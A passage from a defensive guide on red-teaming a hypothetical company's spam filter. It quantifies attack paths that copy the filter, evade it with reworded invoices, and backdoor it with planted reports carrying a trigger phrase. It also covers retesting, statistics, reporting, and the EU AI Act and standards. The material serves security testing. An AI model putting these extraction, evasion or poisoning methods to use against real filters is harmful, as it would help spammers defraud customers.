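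Fernmail could make the same mistake with its filter. Suppose the filter occasionally gives test accounts a wrong result, and this lowers a copy's agreement with it from 90% to 75%. The engineers might declare the defence a success. But the spammer could keep training the copy on public mail. Training on public data greatly improved Rigaki and Garcia's copies of antivirus products. If the improved copy gets 47 invoices through the filter instead of 48, the defence has barely reduced evasion.

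In the experiment with hidden scores, by contrast, agreement changed little but successful evasion clearly fell. Intermediate measurements can help explain a result, but the engineers should judge each defence by how many invoices get through.

### A procedure for retesting

1. *Run every path without the defences.* The engineers use the same invoices, query budget and working hours that they will use in later runs. For planted reports, they work in the isolated training pipeline.
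2. *Set each detector's threshold on honest traffic.* They choose the highest rate of false alarms that Fernmail would accept and fix the threshold before seeing any attack results. Otherwise they may tune the detector to the attacks in the test.
3. *Switch on one defence at a time.* They run every path again, including those the defence shouldn't affect. The testers know how the defence works and may change their attack in response. They prepare new messages for each run, as a spammer would.
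4. *Switch on all the defences together.* If a path does better than it did against one of the defences alone, the engineers switch off the others in turn to find the cause.
5. *Count the honest customers affected in each run.* These include customers whose accounts Fernmail suspends, whose reports it ignores, or whose mail it newly blocks.

Suppose the results for 200 invoices look like this:

| Defences | Direct search | Independent surrogate | Copy | Planted reports | Honest customers affected per week |
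|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | 51 | 124 | 0 |
| Detector for similar messages | 6 | 44 | 48 | 124 | 35 |
| Detector for copying | 30 | 60 | 33 | 124 | 20 |
| Checks on reports | 30 | 60 | 51 | 40 | 15 |
| Training on reworded spam | 14 | 25 | 22 | 140 | 5 |
| All four | 3 | 18 | 12 | 70 | 70 |

The detector for similar messages nearly stops direct search. It has less effect on attacks that use the independent surrogate, because 40 of those 60 invoices pass on the first attempt and only the other 20 depend on searching the live filter. Training on reworded spam works better than either detector against attacks that use either surrogate, and it affects fewer customers.

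The planted reports get 40 invoices delivered when checking reports is Fernmail's only defence, but 70 when it uses all four defences. Training on reworded spam probably causes the increase, since it also made the planted reports more effective when it was the only defence. If the result holds across several pairs of filters, Fernmail might need to check reports more strictly before it trains on reworded spam.

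A false alarm rate can look smaller than it is. Juuti and colleagues divided honest traffic into blocks of 50 queries and counted the share of blocks with at least one alarm. One traffic-sign setting gave a rate of 0.6%. If alarms were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 messages, or 20 blocks, would have a chance of

1 − 0.994²⁰ ≈ 11%

of setting off at least one. In practice, alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same few customers, such as companies that send newsletters. Fernmail should therefore report how many customers each defence affects and what kind of mail they send, as well as the overall rate.

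## Calculating the success rate of a whole path and judging the result

Fernmail's tables so far show how many invoices one run of each attack delivers. A real attempt might end much earlier, for example if Fernmail closes the spammer's test accounts halfway through the copying. To estimate how often a whole path succeeds, the engineers also have to repeat the early stages and combine the success rates of all the stages.

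### When to multiply stage rates

For a path with stages A, B and C, the chance that all three succeed is

Pr[A] × Pr[B, given A] × Pr[C, given A and B]

Each stage's success rate after the first must be measured only on attempts that passed the earlier stages. Multiplying rates measured separately gives the right answer only if success at each stage is independent of success at the earlier ones, which is usually not the case in attacks.

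Suppose the engineers reword 100 fake invoices and 30 pass the filter. Reviewers read all 100 and decide that 80 would still persuade a customer to pay. Only 18 of the 30 that passed are persuasive, because the wordings that get past the filter tend to be the oddest. The second rate is therefore 18/30, or 60%, and the share of invoices that both pass and persuade is 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. Using the 80% rate for all 100 invoices would give 24%, which is too high.

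The engineers could make the same mistake at the copying stage. Suppose Fernmail's detector would stop 6 of 20 copying runs, and those 6 probe the filter hardest and would produce the best copies. Invoices prepared on the other 14 copies pass 30% of the time, and those prepared on the 6 would pass 45%. The average over all 20 copies is 34.5%, but it includes copies that no spammer could finish, so the right figure for the next stage is 30%.

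### The path through a copied filter

Here is a full calculation for Fernmail. The numbers are invented and don't continue the earlier tables.

| Stage | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copying run finishes undetected | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| An invoice prepared on a finished copy passes the filter | 700 | 210 | 30% |
| An invoice that passes still serves its purpose | 210 | 126 | 60% |

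The engineers prepared 50 invoices on each of the 14 finished copies, 700 in total. They count every invoice they started with, including any they couldn't get past the copy. The last stage is separate because software can check during the search that a payment link works, but people have to judge whether a customer would believe the message.

A spammer whom Fernmail catches copying can still fall back on a public spam filter as a surrogate. Suppose invoices prepared on the public filter pass 18% of the time, and 60% of those also serve their purpose. The success rate of the whole path is then

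(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.18) × 0.60 = 15.8%

In the control condition, a spammer who uses only the public filter succeeds with 0.18 × 0.60 = 10.8% of invoices. Copying adds five percentage points to that rate.

The calculation also shows how much Fernmail could gain from a better detector. Even if the detector caught every copying run, 10.8% of invoices would still succeed because attackers could fall back on a public surrogate. Without that surrogate, the path would succeed 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 12.6% of the time, and a perfect detector would reduce that to zero. The value of detecting copying therefore depends heavily on the public surrogate, which Fernmail doesn't control.

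The 18% could be too high or too low here, because the calculation applies it to a spammer who has just set off an alarm. If Fernmail then inspects similar mail more closely and only 10% of those invoices pass, the path's success rate falls to 14.4%. But the spammer keeps all the answers received before the alarm, and a partial copy trained on them might work better than the public filter. The engineers should measure the fallback after a simulated alarm and let the tester use whatever the interrupted run produced.

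### The path through planted reports

Suppose that in 5 of 20 simulated attempts, enough planted reports survive Fernmail's checks to enter the weekly retraining. The chance of entry is then 0.25. When the reports get in, 62% of invoices containing the trigger phrase pass, and when they don't, 10% pass anyway. The success rate is

0.25 × 0.62 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 23%

compared with 10% for a spammer who just uses the phrase. The clean filters in the two-by-two comparison supply that 10%. There is no further factor for usefulness here, because adding a phrase to the footer leaves the rest of the invoice as it was.

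The 62% must be measured on filters trained on the reports that survived the checks. The checks usually remove some reports and leave others, so the engineers can divide the attempts into three groups by how many reports survived, such as "none", "some" and "most", and measure the triggered success rate in each.

The 23% average also applies only to a spammer who sends the invoices without checking whether the backdoor works. The spammer can check this fairly reliably by sending one marked invoice to a test account after each retraining. A spammer who waits for a good result before starting the real campaign would get close to 62% of invoices through.

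The spammer can also try again the following week. If each week's attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four weeks would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. But the same checks will probably reject the same kind of report every time, so the true figure could be much closer to 25%. To estimate it, the engineers would have to simulate several weeks of attempts by the same spammer.

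### How much evidence is behind each rate

Seven hundred invoices sounds like a large sample, but they came from only 14 copies. If one copy happens to match the filter well, most of its 50 invoices may pass, and if another is poor, most of its invoices may fail. The within-copy correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if the choice of copy makes no difference and 1 if all the invoices from a copy have the same result. With k copies and m invoices from each, the test is worth about as much as

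k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. For Fernmail, with ρ = 0.2, that is 700 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 700 / 10.8, or about 65.

The 30% pass rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 700 independent trials, but with 65 the margin is about 11 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 41%. Those limits give a success rate for the whole path of between 11% and 20%. At the lower end, copying adds almost nothing to the 10.8% that the public filter achieves, so the engineers can't yet be confident that copying helps.

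Preparing more invoices on the same copies would hardly reduce the uncertainty. Even 1,000 invoices from each of the 14 copies would be equivalent to only about 70 independent trials. With 25 invoices from each of 28 copies, the total would still be 700, but they would be equivalent to about 121 independent trials. The engineers should also use different invoices for different copies when estimating this rate. If all the copies start from the same 50 invoices, one that is easy to disguise may pass every time, which makes the trials even less independent.

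The chance of finishing undetected is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 runs, which give a 95% range of roughly 48% to 85%. Across that range, the final figure would only vary between about 14% and 17%, because a spammer who gets caught can fall back on the public filter. So if the engineers have time for more work, they should build more copies to measure the pass rate more precisely, rather than focus on refining the detection rate.

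To get one range that reflects all the stages, they can resample the runs. They draw 20 copying runs at random, with repeats allowed, from the 20 they carried out, keep each run's invoices together, and recalculate the result. They do the same with the invoices prepared on the public filter. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is an approximate range for the whole path. Drawing individual invoices instead of whole runs would again wrongly treat them as 700 independent trials.

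#### When nothing gets through

If none of 100 invoices passes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. At that rate, a spammer who sends 10,000 invoices would get about 300 through.

This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent trials. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, Fernmail would need about 3,000 trials without a success. If all 100 failed invoices came from one copy, the result is mainly evidence that this copy was bad.

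#### Why the best copy is misleading

A tester who builds 14 copies and reports only the best one is likely to overstate the path's success rate. Even if every copy had a true pass rate of 30%, the best of the 14 would score about 41% on its 50 invoices by chance. Using 41% in the calculation would raise the path's success rate from 15.8% to 20.5%, although the attack had not improved.

With a correlation of 0.2, the copies' true rates also differ, typically by about 20 points from the average. The best copy may well get more than half its invoices through. But a spammer with 5,000 test messages can build only one copy from 4,000 messages, and it's more likely to be an ordinary one. Building 14 would take 56,000 messages, plus more to find the best one.

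If Fernmail thinks a spammer has the resources to do this, it should treat choosing the best copy as a separate stage, count the resources that stage uses, and measure the chosen copy's pass rate on fresh invoices.

### Several attempts by the same spammer

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives the chance of at least one success in n attempts when the attempts are independent and each has probability p of succeeding. A spammer's attempts usually aren't independent, because they share a copy of the filter, a set of accounts and a style of wording. For example, sending exactly the same invoice to a frozen filter ten times gives the same result each time, unless the filter involves chance.

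Suppose half of all copies get 60% of invoices through and the other half get none through, for an average of 30%. The table compares ten invoices from a single such copy with ten independent invoices that each have a 30% chance of getting through.

| | Ten independent invoices | Ten invoices from one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that pass | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that at least one passes | 97% | 50% |
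| Chance that at least five pass | 15% | 42% |

The usual formula therefore overstates the chance of a single success and can badly understate the chance of many. A company that relied on the first column would worry too much about one disastrous mistake and too little about a large campaign.

Later attempts also depend on earlier results. If an invoice is blocked, the spammer may learn what to change, or Fernmail may close the account. If it is delivered, the spammer can send the same wording to thousands of people.

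For this reason, the engineers should also simulate whole campaigns. Each simulated spammer builds a new copy, prepares invoices, reacts to the results, and stops when the budget or the time runs out. The engineers then count how many campaigns get a fake invoice to a hundred customers in a day, which is the harm Fernmail chose at the start. They can use this count to check whether the combined figure is realistic, and the stage rates to see where campaigns fail.

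### Turning the result into a decision

Whether a success rate of 15.8% is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is, how many successes it takes to cause that harm, what the attack costs, and how likely Fernmail is to notice in time. The same rate would be intolerable in a system that reads road signs, but might be manageable in a spam filter if Fernmail can stop a campaign quickly.

OWASP notes that a single evasive input may be enough to cause unacceptable harm in some systems, while in others it takes a series. Under its rule, a system fails the test if any feasible input has unacceptable consequences. This rule suits systems where one input is enough. A spam filter always lets some spam through, so Fernmail needs a limit on how much.

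Whether copying is worthwhile also depends on how many successes the spammer needs. If every customer needs a differently worded invoice, a spammer using the public filter has to send 100 / 0.108, or about 926 invoices, for a hundred of them to succeed. With a finished copy, the spammer has to send 100 / 0.18, or about 556, which is 370 fewer. Only 70% of copying runs finish, so the average saving is 259 messages per hundred successes, while building a copy takes 4,000 messages. The spammer would therefore need about 1,500 successful invoices to make up for the messages used in copying. Copying could still become worthwhile sooner if the spammer loses accounts when invoices are blocked, as in the earlier comparison of blocked and delivered messages.

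If the spammer can send the same wording to everyone, though, one successful invoice may be enough, and Fernmail's response time matters most. At 20 customers a minute, the hundredth customer receives the invoice after five minutes. If staff took half an hour to act on an alarm, they would be too late to prevent the harm, even if the alarm detected every campaign.

In its advice on testing language models for prompt injection (feeding a model hostile instructions), OWASP would let a system pass despite a successful attack if an alert and a fast enough response reduce the harm to an acceptable level. Fernmail can use the same reasoning, but it has to time the response in a drill. OWASP also warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes just because they were rare in the test.

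Fernmail should write down its pass mark before it sees any results. For example, it might require 95% confidence that fewer than one campaign in 20 reaches a hundred customers. By the rule of three, that takes about 60 independent campaigns with no successes. If Fernmail can run only 20 and all of them fail, it could conclude only that the rate is probably below about 14%.

The filter passes if the whole range is below the limit and fails if the whole range is above it. If the limit falls inside the range, the test is inconclusive, and Fernmail can run more campaigns or act as if the filter had failed. A company that looked only at the average could pass a filter even though the path's true success rate was well above the company's limit.

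The stage rates also help Fernmail choose a remedy. Stopping all copying would reduce the first path's success rate from 15.8% to 10.8%, and removing every planted report would reduce the second's from 23% to 10%. Halving the pass rate of invoices prepared on either surrogate would reduce the first path's rate to 7.9%, a larger reduction than stopping all copying. Fernmail would still have to rerun the tests after any change, since one defence can weaken another.

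### What the report should contain

Someone who wasn't involved in the test should be able to check the calculation and see what it covered. Fernmail's report should include:

- the harmful outcome, the pass mark, and the rules for a feasible invoice, all with the date on which the engineers fixed them;
- the version of the filter, its training data and update schedule, and the defences that were on;
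- the assumed spammer's access, knowledge, working hours and query budget;
- the number of attempts and successes at every stage of every path, including runs that failed or that the detector stopped;
- the results of the control conditions, so that readers can see what copying or poisoning added;
- the number of separately trained copies and poisoned filters, the range around each result, and how the engineers calculated it;
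- the number of campaigns that Fernmail detected, how quickly staff responded, and how many honest customers the defences affected;
- the paths that the engineers did not test, with the reason for each;
- the events that would make the results out of date.

Untested paths are easy to leave out of a report because they have no results. OWASP's advice on testing AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, treats gaps in coverage as findings. If Fernmail had no time to test the path that combines copying with planted reports, the report should state this next to the other results. Otherwise a manager may take an empty row to mean that the path is safe. OWASP also recommends giving observed rates instead of a single pass or fail, and including the steps needed to reproduce each finding. Fernmail should keep those steps and the working invoices in a restricted appendix,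 since a spammer could use them too.

Some events call for a full retest:

- a new type of model or a new source of training data;
- a change to test accounts, to the "not spam" button or to what the filter reveals about its scores;
- a new public model that would make a better surrogate;
- a newly published attack that fits one of the paths;
- a new defence, or a change to an old one;
- a real campaign that gets through.

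Weekly retraining also changes the filter, but Fernmail can't repeat hundreds of hours of work every week. It could run a small fixed set of altered invoices through each new filter and order a full retest if the pass rate moves by more than an agreed amount. Since that set can miss new weaknesses, the report should also expire after a stated period, even if none of the listed events occurs.

### What the law and standards require

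The EU's AI Act and the new international standard on AI security list the attacks separately, and neither expressly requires a company to test one attack as preparation for another.

Article 15 of the AI Act, available on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate, a provider's technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data, attacks on pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The article doesn't name a test or set a maximum success rate for attacks. It requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy, but not how often attacks succeed. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

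In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in these provisions and present their analysis as a contribution toward developing the missing measurement methods.

Some providers would arguably still have to test combined attacks, because Article 15 requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. If a provider knows that outsiders can easily copy its model, and that copies make evasion much easier, testing evasion alone would leave out part of the risk. However, this argument interprets a general phrase, and a provider could reasonably object that the law doesn't mention combined attacks.

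#### When Article 15 applies

The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late preparation of technical standards as one of the reasons. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the new dates are:

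- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as biometrics, employment, education and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, or that fall under EU product safety law in another way.

A spam filter for small businesses doesn't clearly fit either group, so Fernmail probably has no duty under Article 15. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts most high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

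The amendment also confirms that a high-risk system can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 another way, by falling under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of products with digital elements, and meeting certain conditions in that law. These conditions require, among other things, that both the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the law's essential cybersecurity requirements, according to Prighter's *Chapter 1*, a copy of the law's opening articles. This route doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, which remain subject to Article 15. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition, the conditions begin to apply on 11 December 2027, nine days after the first of the AI Act's new dates.

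#### The standards

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090 in October 2026. Its stated aim is to inform organisations about the consequences of security threats to AI systems and about how to detect and mitigate them (ISO/IEC, 2026). This makes it guidance, so a company can't fail it the way it could fail a test with fixed requirements.

ISO27001security's independent summary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion and model stealing, with about a page of advice on each. One of the standard's main clauses covers how mitigations interact with threats and with one another. This is relevant to Fernmail's problem of defences that weaken other defences, but testing whether a stolen model leads to evasion is a separate matter.

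*prEN 18282* (2026), a draft from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, comes closer to specifying combined tests. It is meant to help providers meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. It classifies model extraction as a confidentiality attack, which links extraction to the article's list. Its chapter on testing has separate clauses for poisoning, adversarial attacks and confidentiality, followed by one called "Composite and red-team testing". Other clauses cover acceptance criteria and the points in a system's life that trigger a test. The heading alone doesn't show whether "composite" means a chain in which each attack prepares the next or just a test that includes several attacks.

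The draft's wording may still change before it becomes a standard. The German standards body DIN (2026) took public comments on it until 15 July 2026, and a catalogue entry for the CEN and CENELEC draft lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. To speed up work on the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the usual final vote on such drafts if the consultation goes well. Comments would then have to wait for the next version, so any ambiguity about composite testing could remain in the first.

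OWASP's guide, whose evasion test already includes surrogates, may also have had some influence here. OWASP's *AI Exchange* claims on its home page to have shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the European draft.
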